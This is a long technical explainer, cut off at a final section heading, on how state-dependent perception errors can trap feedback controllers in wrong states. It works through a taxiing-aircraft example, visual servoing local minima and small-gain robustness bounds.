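# How Controllers Keep Systems in States Where Perception Is Wrong

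## The perception and control loop, and errors that depend on the state

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for it. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. Self-driving cars, drones and robots often have to work from camera images, which don't directly contain the numbers a controller needs, such as the distance between a car and the middle of its lane. A learned component called the perception module, usually a neural network, estimates those numbers from the image. Its estimates are never exact, and in many systems the large errors cluster in particular situations, such as when a car is near the edge of the road or facing a low sun. The controller acts on the estimates, its actions move the vehicle, and the vehicle's new position determines what the camera captures next. A perception error can therefore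 take the vehicle to a place where the same error happens again.

### One turn of the loop

The state of a system, written x, is the set of quantities that fix where it is and how it moves. For a car holding a steady speed in a lane, the offset from the lane centre and the heading will do. Time runs in steps, numbered k. At each step the camera turns the current state into an image, the perception map turns the image into an estimate of part of the state, the controller (or policy) turns the estimate into an action, and the dynamics, meaning the physics of the vehicle, turn the state and the action into the next state:

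z(k) = g(x(k))

estimate(k) = p(z(k))

u(k) = π(estimate(k))

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

Engineers usually know f well, and they chose π themselves. The perception map p is software they can run as often as they like. The awkward part is g, because nobody has a formula for what a real road looks like from every position. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, whose example is a car with a camera on its dashboard, dealt with this by treating the camera and the network as a single sensor. They defined the perception error function

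e(x) = p(g(x)) − Cx

where Cx is the part of the state that perception should report (C is a matrix that picks it out). The error is the estimate minus the truth, written as a function of the true state. Putting it back into the loop gives

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(Cx(k) + e(x(k)))).

The image has dropped out. What remains is a controller with a perfect sensor, plus an error that the current state determines.

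The notation e(x) leaves out the environment. Weather, light and other vehicles change the picture a camera takes from the same spot, so Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write the next state as a function of both the current state and the environment. e(x) therefore describes the error in a single environment, such as a given runway on a clear morning, and the same runway at night has a different error function.

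### Errors that come afresh and errors that come back

Textbook models of sensors mostly treat error as noise, meaning that the error at each step is independent of the earlier ones. Suppose a lane estimate has a typical error of 30 cm of this kind. Readings too far to the left cancel readings too far to the right, so the average of thirty readings has a typical error of only 30/√30, or about 5.5 cm. The steering jitters a little around the correct line.

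Suppose instead that the error depends only on the state. The car is 40 cm left of centre, on a stretch with the sun ahead, and the network estimates 10 cm. As long as the car stays there, the camera takes nearly the same picture and the network returns nearly the same wrong estimate. Averaging thirty estimates still leaves an error of about 30 cm, because every one of them contains it. The error ends only when the state changes, and the controller changes the state in response to the wrong estimate.

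Real perception errors mix the two kinds. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) argues that the size of the error is often more closely related to the state than to time. Its examples are camera images that blur at high speed and LiDAR (laser ranging) beams that reflect away when the sensor faces its surroundings at certain angles. This claim is weaker than saying that the same error repeats exactly whenever the system returns to a state. Blurred images may give estimates that scatter widely on both sides of the true value, and those errors partly average out, whereas a bias, an error with the same sign each time the vehicle is in that state, does not.

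### Scoring recorded images and letting the network drive

The usual check on a perception map is an open-loop test, which scores the map on a fixed set of recorded or sampled inputs that its outputs cannot change. For example, an engineer drives along a motorway, records ten thousand dashboard images with the true lane offset for each, and later compares the network's estimates with those offsets. The engineer steered and kept the car in its lane throughout, so the network's errors could not affect where the car went.

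In a closed-loop run, the controller steers the car using the network's estimates. If the network estimates that the car is 30 cm further left than it is, the controller moves it to the right, and the next image shows the road from a position the human driver may never have occupied. The state-visit distribution of a controller and perception map is the share of time the car spends in each state under their control. A careful human might stay within 20 cm of the lane centre 95% of the time, while a biased network driving the same car on the same road might keep it 40 cm to one side most of the time.

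Formal verification, in which software tries to prove a property for every input in some set, can also be open-loop or closed-loop. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes open-loop verification as proving properties of a network's outputs for permitted inputs, and closed-loop verification as proving properties of the feedback between the network and the physics. A common open-loop property is local robustness, which means that if no pixel in an image changes by more than δ, the output changes by less than ε. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that proving local robustness does not establish closed-loop safety. Each small change in the output moves the vehicle slightly, and the next image comes from the new position,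 so a guarantee about single images does not limit where the vehicle is after thirty of them.

### The taxiing aircraft

Much of the research on these loops uses one simulated task, in which an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway. The task comes from TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes tests in which TaxiNet steered a simulated plane for 30 seconds at a time. Boeing's main requirement was that the plane stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

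Later work mostly sets a looser limit. In the version that Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied, the aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan on runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, rendered in the flight simulator X-Plane. A camera on the right wing supplies colour images. A convolutional network (the standard type for image processing) estimates the lateral offset d from the centreline in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. The speed v is a constant 5 m/s, and the aircraft fails when it is 10 m or more from the centreline on either side. With s for the distance travelled down the runway, the motion is

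rate of change of d = v sin θ

rate of change of s = v cos θ

rate of change of θ = u

and the steering law, which uses the estimates in place of the true values, is

u = tan(−0.74 × estimated offset − 0.44 × estimated heading error).

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) gives these equations of motion. The 2022 paper swaps the sine and cosine, which would make an aircraft pointing straight down the runway slide sideways at full speed.

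The expression inside the tangent is an angle in degrees, so the law steers by 0.74° for each metre of offset and 0.44° for each degree of heading error. An aircraft 10 m off the centreline with no heading error gets a sensible steering angle of 7.4°, whereas 7.4 radians would be more than a full turn. In radians, the offset gain is about −0.013 per metre and the heading gain is still −0.44. The resulting u is a turn rate in radians per second. This agrees with the slightly fuller model in ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, where the turn rate is (v/L) tan φ for a steering angle φ and a distance L of 5 m between the front and back wheels. At 5 m/s, v/L is 1 per second, so the turn rate in radians per second equals tan φ.

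With perfect estimates, the control law is stable and steers the aircraft gently. For small angles, the equations reduce to those of a damped spring, and an aircraft that starts parallel to the centreline corrects about four fifths of its offset in ten seconds.

Perception errors change the aircraft's path one control step at a time. Suppose the aircraft is 4 m to the right of the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and the controller runs once a second, as in Cai and colleagues' version. With a correct estimate, the aircraft turns left at about 3° per second, and after one second it is 3.87 m from the centreline with its nose 3° towards it. If the network instead estimates an offset of 1 m, the turn rate is 0.74° per second, and after one second the aircraft is still 3.97 m from the centreline. The camera then takes the second image 3 cm closer to the centreline and 5 m further along the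 runway. If the network makes this error throughout that part of the runway's width, it will make nearly the same error again.

The distance s down the runway does not appear in the equations for offset and heading, so with a perfect sensor it would not affect the steering. With a camera, it does affect the steering, because each stretch of runway looks different. In the morning, one painted side marking is enough to send the aircraft off the runway.

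Results from ordinary runs still look good. Julian and colleagues tested an earlier controller for the same aircraft, with a smaller network and a similar proportional law, in 400 closed-loop simulations under four cloud conditions. The starting offsets were spread evenly over 5 m on either side of the centreline, so the average starting distance from it was 2.5 m. After 20 seconds, the average was 0.287 m and the largest was 1.015 m. The controller steered well, so most of the images in a long run of this sort come from a narrow strip near the centreline.

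### Why estimation and control do not come apart

Control theory justifies designing perception and steering separately for the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, which has linear dynamics, a penalty that grows with the square of deviations and of control effort, and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of fixed size. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that an engineer can design the steering law as if the state were known exactly, design a Kalman filter (a running estimator that weighs each new reading against a prediction) from the sensor and noise models, and feed the filter's estimate into the steering law. No controller with access to the same measurements does better. This result is the separation principle, and acting on an estimate as though it were the true state is called certainty equivalence. The taxiing law also relies on certainty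 equivalence, but it uses raw network outputs without a filter.

The result holds because, in the LQG problem, commands change the state but don't affect how accurately the sensor measures it. The filter's uncertainty depends on the dynamics and the noise, whatever the controller does.

Errors that depend on the state undermine this argument in two ways. First, a Kalman filter assumes that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the others. If it receives the same 30 cm error thirty times, its computed uncertainty shrinks with every reading while its estimate stays wrong. Second, Dean and colleagues note that perception errors will not follow a Gaussian distribution, so LQG control is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. They work with bounds on the size of the error instead.

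The other problem is that commands now influence the quality of the next measurement. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, has a small example. A system moves along a line, and before the next reading its position has a variance (squared uncertainty) of 2. With a sensor of noise variance 1 everywhere, the reading cuts this to 2/3 wherever the system has gone. Now let the noise variance be 1 + x², so that the sensor gets worse away from zero. A command that keeps the system at 0 still leaves a variance of 2/3. A command that moves it to 2 raises the noise variance to 5, the filter's weight on the new reading falls from 2/3 to 2/7, and the remaining variance is 10/7, more than twice as large. (The filter in the example evaluates the noise at the predicted position, which is an approximation.)

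The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this situation around 1960. He used the term dual control because a controller facing uncertainty must both direct the system and probe it for information. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse later defined control as having a dual effect when past commands change the uncertainty of the state estimate. They argued that, for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if there is no dual effect. The absence of a dual effect is still sufficient, but Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel found an error in the proof that it is necessary and gave a counterexample. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, add that at a single decision step certainty equivalence can remain optimal even when the command affects what the controller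 learns, provided the expected future cost does not depend on that command.

So a dual effect removes a guarantee, but how much performance is lost depends on the problem. In the simulations of human arm movements in *Dissociable Effects of Urgency and Evidence Accumulation during Reaching*, noise that grew with the signals broke the independence of estimation and control but barely changed the model's behaviour. The loss can also be large enough to change the path a person takes. In *When Optimal Feedback Control Is Not Enough*, Yeo, Franklin and Wolpert (2016) asked people to move a cursor to a target without seeing their hand. The cursor was visible only while it moved in a certain direction, and more visible the faster it moved. Participants learned curved paths that made the cursor visible near the end of the movement, and when the target lay in the direction that hid the cursor, they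 overshot it and came back. An optimal controller whose sensor noise depended on the movement produced similar curves, and its deviations from a straight line correlated with theirs (R² = 0.85).

The taxiing law includes no such detour. For a given pair of estimates, it issues the same command whether or not the network is accurate on that stretch of runway.

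## How a controller settles in a state that perception misreads

The taxiing law steers straight ahead whenever its two inputs are zero, wherever the aircraft is. Most feedback controllers similarly stop correcting once the measured deviation is zero. If a perception network outputs zero when the vehicle is away from the target, the controller stops correcting there too, and the vehicle can stay in that state indefinitely.

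### Where the estimate is zero

Take a vehicle whose only state is x, its offset from the centreline in metres. At each step the controller removes a fraction K of the offset that the network estimates:

x(k+1) = x(k) − K p(x(k))

Here p(x) is short for the estimate that the network computes from the picture taken at x, so p(x) = x + e(x). The vehicle rests when x(k+1) equals x(k). That requires p(x*) = 0, or

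e(x*) = −x*

The centreline solves this equation when the network makes no error there. Any other solution is a spurious equilibrium, a wrong state where the system rests because perception reports that it is on target. The error at a spurious equilibrium is as large as its distance from the centreline. If the error stays below 30 cm everywhere the vehicle can go, every equilibrium therefore lies within 30 cm of the centreline. An average error of 30 cm does not guarantee this, because large errors in a few states can create an equilibrium farther away.

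Whether the vehicle stays at x* after a small push depends on the slope p′(x*), the rate at which the estimate changes as the vehicle moves sideways. Close to x* the estimate is roughly p′(x*) times the deviation x − x*, so each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − K p′(x*). The deviation dies out when

|1 − K p′(x*)| < 1

which means that K p′(x*) lies between 0 and 2. A stable spurious equilibrium therefore looks to the controller just like the real target: the estimate is positive on one side, negative on the other, and each correction points back towards x*. With a negative slope the corrections point away and the vehicle leaves. With a slope of zero, as when a network outputs "centred" for every position on a dark stretch of road, the vehicle keeps whatever offset it had when it arrived.

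If p is continuous, two stable resting points always have an unstable one between them, because the estimate has to fall back through zero before it can rise through zero again. When the vehicle moves in small steps, this unstable point separates the basins of attraction, the sets of starting states that lead to each stable point.

A controller that uses several measurements can settle in a state where the estimates aren't all zero. The taxiing aircraft holds its offset when it points straight down the runway and 0.74 times the estimated offset plus 0.44 times the estimated heading error equals zero. Suppose the aircraft is 6 m to the right of the centreline and parallel to it, but the network estimates that the offset is 1 m and the nose is turned 1.68° towards the centreline. The two terms cancel, and the aircraft stays parallel to the centreline and 6 m from it for as long as the runway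 ahead produces those estimates.

### A side stripe at 6 m

A runway with one painted stripe shows how much the controller matters. The centreline is at 0, the vehicle can start anywhere from −10 to 10 m with equal probability, and the stripe is at 6 m. The estimate is correct everywhere except between 5 and 7 m, where the network measures the offset from the stripe instead of the centreline:

p(x) = x − 6 for x between 5 and 7, and p(x) = x elsewhere

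The error in this band is −6 m, so x* = 6 satisfies e(x*) = −x*. The perceived position x + e(x) has slope 1 there, so the point is stable for any gain K between 0 and 2. Each step multiplies the distance from the stripe by |1 − K|, which is less than 1, so a vehicle that enters the band never leaves it.

In an open-loop test with images spread evenly across the 20 m, the network misreads 10% of the images, but the vehicle can end at the stripe from a much larger share of starting positions. With K = 0.1, a vehicle starting at 10 m moves to 9, 8.1, 7.29 and then 6.56 m. At 6.56 m the network estimates an offset of 0.56 m, so the vehicle moves to 6.50 and then 6.45 m, approaching 6 m. Any vehicle that starts beyond 7 m has to cross the band to reach the centreline, and at this gain its steps are too short to carry it over. The vehicle therefore ends at the stripe from 25% of starting positions,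 made up of the 10% inside the band and the 15% between 7 and 10 m.

With K = 0.5, a vehicle starting from the same 10 m moves straight to 5 m, the edge of the band, and one starting between 7 and 10 m lands below 5 m. The vehicle crosses the whole band between two pictures, so the camera never takes the misleading picture. Only the 10% of starts that are inside the band end at the stripe.

| Gain K | Starts that end at the stripe | Share |
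|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 to 10 m | 25% |
| 0.3 | 5 to 7 m and 7.14 to 10 m | 24.3% |
| 0.4 | 5 to 7 m and 8.33 to 10 m | 18.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 5 to 7 m | 10% |
| 1.6 | 5 to 7 m and −10 to −8.33 m | 18.3% |

At K = 0.4, a vehicle that starts at 8 m moves to 4.8 m and then reaches the centreline, while one that starts at 9 m moves to 5.4 m and stays at the stripe. At K = 1.6, the controller overshoots so far that it sends vehicles from the far left of the runway into the band on the right.

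A high gain is not a remedy. K is the fraction of the estimated offset that the vehicle corrects between two pictures, so it depends on the camera as well as the steering. If a vehicle halves its offset every second and takes one picture per second, its gain is 0.5, and 10% of starts end at the stripe. If engineers install a camera that takes ten pictures per second without changing how fast the vehicle corrects, the gain per picture falls to about 0.07 and the share rises to 25%. Real vehicles move continuously and take many pictures, so the low-gain rows are the realistic ones. The taxiing aircraft moved 13 cm sideways in its first second of correction, so it could not jump a 2 m band.

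### Errors that repeat without memory

Vehicles that end at the stripe get a wrong estimate at every step once they enter the band. The others never enter it, and all their estimates are correct. With K = 0.1, every run has settled after four steps, and from then on 25% of runs get only wrong estimates while the rest get only correct ones. Ten wrong estimates in a row occur in a quarter of the closed-loop runs, but would occur about once in a million tries if each estimate had an independent 25% chance of being wrong.

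The correlation between errors at consecutive steps is exactly 1, although the network computes each estimate from a single image and stores nothing. Errors persist because the vehicle stays where the network misreads its position. An average can therefore match the open-loop score and hide the problem. With K = 0.5, the long-run error rate is 10%, the same as in the open-loop test, but one vehicle in ten accounts for all the errors.

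Test data from ordinary driving may not contain the error at all. In the example, the estimate is perfect within 2 m of the centreline, so the network shows zero error on images gathered there. If 95% of the test images come from within 2 m and the other 5% are spread evenly over the full width, the network still misreads only 0.5% of the set. Closed-loop tests can also miss the error if every run starts too close to the centreline. For any gain up to 1, a vehicle that starts within 5 m of the centreline stays within 5 m and never reaches the band where the network is wrong. The network in the example has one isolated fault, but errors in real networks often grow with distance from the training data, which makes faults more likely in rarely visited states.

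### Passing through, cycling and driving away

A region of bad estimates doesn't always hold the vehicle. The sign of the estimate inside the region determines what happens, as changing the size of the error in the stripe example shows. The gain is 0.1 and the vehicle has just arrived at 6.56 m.

| Estimate | Misread region | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| x − 4 | 5 to 7 m | The vehicle passes through after nine wrong estimates |
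| x − 6 | 5 to 7 m | The vehicle settles at 6 m |
| x − 8 | 5 to 7 m | The vehicle moves in and out of the region at 7 m |
| x − 12 | everything beyond 5 m | The vehicle passes 10 m after ten steps |

With an error of −4 m, the estimate is too small but still positive, so the vehicle moves slowly towards the centreline without coming to rest in the band. It takes nine pictures in the band where the error occurs, whereas a vehicle with perfect estimates would take three.

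An error of −8 m makes the estimate negative throughout the band, so the controller pushes the vehicle outwards. Just beyond 7 m the estimate is correct again, and the controller brings the vehicle back in. The vehicle then repeats a cycle of five or six wrong estimates followed by one correct one. An engineer who saw only the network's output would find estimates of about −1 to −1.7 m, with an occasional one of 7 m. An outlier filter might well discard the 7 m estimates, which are the only correct ones.

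In the last row the resting point still exists, but at 12 m it is off the runway. A controller that steers towards a false target can cause an accident long before it settles. For example, the network that Chakraborty and Bansal tested mistakes the painted side marking for the centreline, which sends the taxiing aircraft off the runway.

### How long a disturbance takes to free the vehicle

Wind, bumps and sensor noise add a random push to each step, and a large enough push takes the vehicle out of the band. Let q be the probability that a vehicle in the region is still there one step later, and suppose q is the same at every step. The chance that a visit lasts at least n steps is q multiplied by itself n − 1 times, and adding these chances up for all n gives the expected length of a visit, or dwell time:

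expected steps in the region = 1/(1 − q)

A system with a 90% chance of staying in the misread state at each step remains there for 10 steps on average, and one with a 99% chance remains for 100. If errors instead occurred independently with a probability of 10%, a run of wrong estimates would last 1.1 steps on average.

At K = 1 the stripe example satisfies the assumption exactly. The controller cancels the whole estimated offset, so a vehicle anywhere in the band lands at 6 m plus the latest push. It stays in the band if the push is smaller than 1 m. For normally distributed pushes with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, q is 95.4% and the vehicle stays for 22 steps on average. Halving the standard deviation to 0.25 m raises the average to about 15,800 steps. Small changes in the weather or road surface can therefore determine whether a fault looks brief or permanent, and the vehicle stays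 in the band longest on calm test days.

At lower gains q varies with the position inside the band, so the formula is only approximate. The direction in which the vehicle leaves the band also matters. With K = 0.1, a push that takes the vehicle to 7.1 m doesn't free it, because the controller moves it back to 6.4 m at the next correct estimate. Only a push that takes it below 5 m lets the controller bring it to the centreline.

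### Local minima in visual servoing

Wrong resting points can also occur without a neural network, and robotics researchers described them in the 1990s. Their work concerned visual servoing, the control of a robot by features in a camera image. A typical task is to bring a camera on a robot's hand to a chosen pose (position and orientation) in front of an object. The controller has the image coordinates that several points on the object should have at the end, and it moves the camera to reduce the difference r between the measured and the desired coordinates. Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke (2016), in *Visual Servoing*, give the basic law as

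v = −λ L⁺ r

where v is the camera's velocity in its six directions of movement and rotation, and λ is a gain. The interaction matrix L relates the motion of the camera to the motion of the points in the image, and L⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that also exists when L is not square.

Three points give six coordinates, enough in principle to fix six directions of motion. But usually four camera poses produce the same image of the three points. r is zero at all four, and the camera stops. The three wrong poses are much like the stripe at 6 m, except that here the measurements are perfect and the image doesn't contain the information to tell the poses apart.

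Engineers therefore use four points or more. But four points give eight coordinates to determine only six velocities, so L⁺ turns some nonzero values of r into a velocity of zero. At a pose with such an r, the contributions of the points cancel and the camera stops at a local minimum of the image error. Chaumette and colleagues show a simulated run in which all the coordinate errors shrink smoothly and the points travel in straight lines, as intended, yet the camera comes to rest far from the goal. This failure is easier to detect than the stripe, where the estimate itself is zero. Here some image error remains, so a program that compares r with zero can raise an alarm.

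*Potential problems of stability and convergence in image-based and position-based visual servoing* (Chaumette, 1998) drew attention to these failures for a camera on a robot's hand and a motionless target. In one case, the camera should view a flat object at an angle. A second pose, roughly a mirror image of the right one, gives a very similar picture, and a camera that starts near the second pose settles there.

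In another of Chaumette's cases, the camera never settles. It is correctly placed in front of a flat object but rotated 180 degrees about its line of sight. Each point in the image has to move to the opposite side, and the straight path there runs through the centre. All the points therefore start to move inwards, as they would if the camera backed away. The controller commands the camera to back away without rotating, and it retreats without limit.

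An alternative is to calculate the camera's pose from the image and control the pose directly. With a perfect pose estimate, this method has no local minima. But it doesn't control where the points appear in the image, and Chaumette (2007), in *Visual Servoing*, warns that from a distant start the object may leave the camera's view, leaving the controller with no measurement to act on. The pose estimate can also change a great deal after a very small shift in the image when it is based on four points in a plane.

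For decades nobody could determine how many wrong resting poses a given task had. Colotti, García Fontán and colleagues (2024), in *Determination of All Stable and Unstable Equilibria for Image-Point-Based Visual Servoing*, rewrote the equilibrium condition as a system of polynomial equations and computed every solution, which took up to 35 hours per task. In three of their test tasks with four points, the controller had the right stable pose, one wrong stable pose, and two saddles, which are equilibria that attract the camera from some directions and repel it in others. The saddles correspond to the unstable point between two stable ones on a line. Of 1,000 runs started within 1 cm and 0.5° of each saddle, 48% to 51% ended at the wrong pose.

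The camera could still settle at the wrong pose when Colotti and colleagues added errors of up to about 5 pixels in the image and 5 cm in the distances. They started runs up to 1 m and 15° from the saddles, and every run ended near one of the two stable poses; 43% of the runs around one saddle and 59% around the other ended at the wrong one. In runs about a hundred times longer than the camera normally needs to converge, it stayed within a volume of 131 cm³ around the wrong pose. Near the border between the basins, the noise meant that the same start could lead to either pose. A real robot with a camera on its arm behaved the same way.

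### What later methods fixed

One group of remedies adds information that is not zero at the wrong pose. In *2 1/2 D visual servoing*, the controller uses the image coordinates of one point, the ratio of its current to its desired distance, and the remaining rotation, which it estimates from the images. These six quantities match the six directions of motion, so there are no surplus coordinates to cancel each other. Malis, Chaumette and Boudet (1999) derived conditions under which this scheme reaches the goal from any starting pose, even when the camera is somewhat miscalibrated.

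Other schemes keep all the image points and add a weighted pose error. The stripe example shows why a modest weight can be enough. Suppose the vehicle also has a satellite receiver that measures x correctly, and the controller acts on p(x) + ρx, where ρ is the weight given to the receiver. Inside the band, this sum is zero at x = 6/(1 + ρ), so the resting point moves from 6 m towards the edge at 5 m as ρ grows. Above ρ = 0.2 there is no resting point in the band, and the vehicle slows down there but passes through.

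In *Convergence of Hybrid Visual Servoing as a Gradient Flow*, Abdul Hafez (2026) found the same kind of threshold for a camera moving in six directions. As the weight on the pose error increases, each local minimum meets a saddle and both vanish. In five benchmark tasks, including those from Colotti and colleagues that have a wrong stable pose, this happened at weights of 0.0011 or less. Designers normally choose weights between 0.1 and 1. Among 496 random arrangements of points, only six had an identified threshold above 0.1. Abdul Hafez also used computer-assisted proofs to certify regions from which the camera must reach the goal. At a weight of 1, these regions cover pure rotations of up to 14° in the least favourable task and 36° in the most favourable. The method works over a much wider range in simulation, where 2,438 of 2,600 runs reached the goal and the other 162 stopped because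 an arm joint reached its limit.

Cowan, Weingarten and Koditschek (2002), in *Visual Servoing via Navigation Functions*, kept the target in view by building the limits of the image into the quantity that the controller minimises. Their controller reaches the goal from almost every starting configuration in which the camera can see all the points on the target, and it keeps them all in view on the way. It needs a model of which configurations leave the points unobstructed.

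The word "almost" is necessary. Abdul Hafez points out that no continuous control law can make one orientation attract every other, because a full turn brings a camera back to where it began. In the five benchmark tasks, the only wrong resting poses found above the threshold weights were saddles near a half turn from the goal. A saddle repels the camera in at least one direction, so a small disturbance is normally enough to dislodge the camera.

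These remedies also depend on the added measurement. If a learned network supplies the pose, it has its own error function, and the weighted sum can be zero in some new wrong state. Obstacles make a controller sensitive to much smaller errors. A vehicle with an obstacle between it and its target must pass on the left or the right, and a smooth steering law has a line dividing the starting positions that lead left from those that lead right. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) proves that near this line arbitrarily small errors in a learned perception map can change where the vehicle ends up, and notes that an adversary could choose errors that hold it at a spurious equilibrium. The stripe had to cause an error of 6 m to hold a vehicle 6 m from its target. With an obstacle, an error of a few centimetres could be enough, provided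 that it keeps changing to push the vehicle back whenever it starts to pass on either side.

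## When perception error and state deviation amplify each other

A perception error that grows with distance from the training data can compound. The error pushes the vehicle slightly off its route, where the camera takes a picture less like those in the training data. The next error is then larger, and the vehicle moves further off. Dean and colleagues derived a condition under which this process dies out. Their analysis covers systems with known linear dynamics, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the command and outside disturbances such as wind.

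### Two bounds that depend on each other

The first bound concerns the network. Let R0 be the largest error at the training states themselves, and let the error slope S limit how fast the error can grow with distance from them. At a distance D from the nearest training state, the error E then satisfies

E ≤ S D + R0

Dean and colleagues assume that this holds only within some radius r of the training states. Beyond r, the error could be anything.

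The second bound concerns the controller. Even with perfect perception, the vehicle would stray from the training states by some distance d, because its route differs from the training routes or because wind pushes it. Perception errors add to this. If no error exceeds E, then

D ≤ d + G E

where G is the closed-loop sensitivity to measurement error, the largest deviation that any sequence of errors of size 1 can cause.

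The vehicle in the previous section removes a fraction K of its estimated offset at each step. An error of 1 m therefore moves it by K metres, and each later step multiplies the remaining displacement by 1 − K. In the worst sequence of errors, all these contributions add up, so G = K/(1 − |1 − K|). For any K up to 1, G is exactly 1, so a constant error of 30 cm moves the resting point by 30 cm. When K is above 1, the vehicle overshoots, errors that alternate in sign reinforce each other, and G rises to K/(2 − K).

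Substituting the second bound into the first gives

E ≤ S (d + G E) + R0

(1 − S G) E ≤ S d + R0

E ≤ (S d + R0)/(1 − S G)

The last step requires S G to be less than 1, which control engineers call a small-gain condition. The deviation is then at most (d + G R0)/(1 − S G), and this must not exceed r, or the vehicle could reach states where S no longer limits the error. Dean and colleagues combine both requirements in one inequality:

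G ≤ (1 − d/r)/(S + R0/r)

Their paper prints the numerator of the error bound as d + R0, but the two bounds above give S d + R0. The printed bound is looser than necessary when S is below 1 and too small when S is above 1.

### A small change in gain

The table shows the two bounds at several gains for a network with S = 0.5 and R0 = 0.1 m, where the planned deviation d is 0.2 m and the radius r is 1 m.

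| Gain K | G | S G | Error bound | Deviation bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 m | 0.6 m |
| 1.09 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 m | 0.8 m |
| 1.14 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.6 m | 1.0 m |
| 1.29 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.0 m | 3.8 m |
| 1.33 | 2.0 | 1.0 | none | none |

The guarantee holds up to a limit of G = 1.33. At G = 1.2 it holds by a margin of 20 cm. At G = 1.8 the deviation of 3.8 m exceeds the 1 m radius, so the guarantee fails even though S G is still below 1.

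The bound adds up the effects of many trips round the loop. At G = 1.2, the planned deviation and the training error together allow an error of 0.2 m. That error can move the vehicle by 0.24 m, which adds 0.12 m of error, and the next trip adds another 0.072 m. Each trip adds 0.6 times as much error as the one before, so the total error approaches 0.5 m. At G = 1.8, each trip adds 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the possible deviation passes 1 m on the third trip.

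The argument uses small errors to prove small deviations and small deviations to prove small errors. This is not circular, because the state at each step depends only on errors at earlier steps. If those errors all stayed below 0.5 m, the vehicle is now within 0.8 m of the training data, where the error is at most 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.5 m. The bound therefore carries over from each step to the next.

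The condition that S G is below 1 also rules out every spurious equilibrium within the radius. At such an equilibrium the error is as large as the offset, so S must be at least 1 if the network is exact on the centreline. G is also at least 1 for this vehicle, so S G would be at least 1, which violates the condition.

### Using the condition in design

Dean and colleagues add the inequality as a constraint when they compute the controller. For a vehicle that follows a series of waypoints, this sets a fixed limit on the combined effect of sensitivity to perception errors, the spacing of the waypoints, and the distance between the route and the training data. A less accurate network therefore leaves less room for a fast or unfamiliar route. The dynamics also limit how small G can be. A constant error always displaces the vehicle described above by the full amount of the error, so no linear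 controller that stabilises it can bring G below 1.

The engineer must also find how fast perception error grows as the system moves away from a training state. Dean and colleagues take many additional images around each training state and use the steepest growth they observe. They then add a margin for the gaps between samples. The margin depends on how abruptly the error can change inside a gap, which the samples cannot establish, so the guarantee still rests on an assumption about images nobody has taken.

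### Why the condition can be necessary

Dean and colleagues prove that the small-gain condition on S and G cannot be weakened for systems in which a constant error does as much harm as any varying error of the same size. For these systems, they construct an error function with slope S that stops the system from settling at its target once G reaches 1/S. The condition is therefore not overly cautious here, although small-gain conditions have a reputation for caution because they assume that every error pushes in the worst direction.

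The vehicle with a gain up to 1 shows how this happens. Suppose the network understates every offset by a fraction S, so that e(x) = −Sx. The vehicle's motion becomes

x(k+1) = (1 − K(1 − S)) x(k)

With S = 0.5, each correction is half as large as it should be, and the vehicle still reaches the centreline. With S = 1, the network outputs "centred" everywhere and the vehicle never corrects its offset. With S above 1, it steers away. Since G is 1 here, the loop fails exactly when S G reaches 1. Dean and colleagues use a different example, a double integrator, which is an object that keeps its speed until a command changes it. The destabilising error is proportional to the object's position and affects the estimates of both position and speed.

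A network with S G above 1 can still work, because S measures only the size of the error, and an error in the right direction can help. For example, if K is 0.1 and the network reports four times the true offset, S and S G are both 3, but the vehicle removes 40% of its offset at each step instead of 10% and reaches the centreline sooner.

### A white circle and a simulated car

Dean and colleagues tested the constrained controllers on two kinds of simulated images. The simpler images show a blurry white circle moving over a black background, and a linear map estimates the circle's position from the 64 × 64 pixels. The others come from a dashboard camera in CARLA, a driving simulator. For these, they tested two perception maps. One used visual odometry, which compares each new image with about 200 reference images taken from known positions, and the other was a small convolutional network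 trained on about 30,000 images. Near the training data, the error of all three maps grew with distance from that data roughly as the theory assumes.

The circle and the car both moved as double integrators in two dimensions and had to follow a repeating route. Dean and colleagues compared their robust controllers with two standard designs in 200 runs. The LQG controller treats estimation and control separately, while the L1 controller minimises the worst deviation that errors up to a fixed size can cause. Both standard designs drove the system away from the training data until perception and control failed together, while the robust controllers stayed near the data.

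The failure of the L1 controller is the more informative result, because that controller is designed for the worst case. But it is designed for errors of a fixed size, and these errors grew as the system moved away. The robust controllers also worked with visual odometry, whose errors can jump when it matches the wrong features, which breaks the smoothness assumption. Dean and colleagues suggest that the car stayed close enough to familiar views to avoid such mismatches.

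The experiments support the mechanism better than the guarantee. The guarantee is about the worst run, but the results are medians and quartiles over 200 runs, which show little about the worst one. The simulated car could also move in any direction, unlike a real car.

### One misread point

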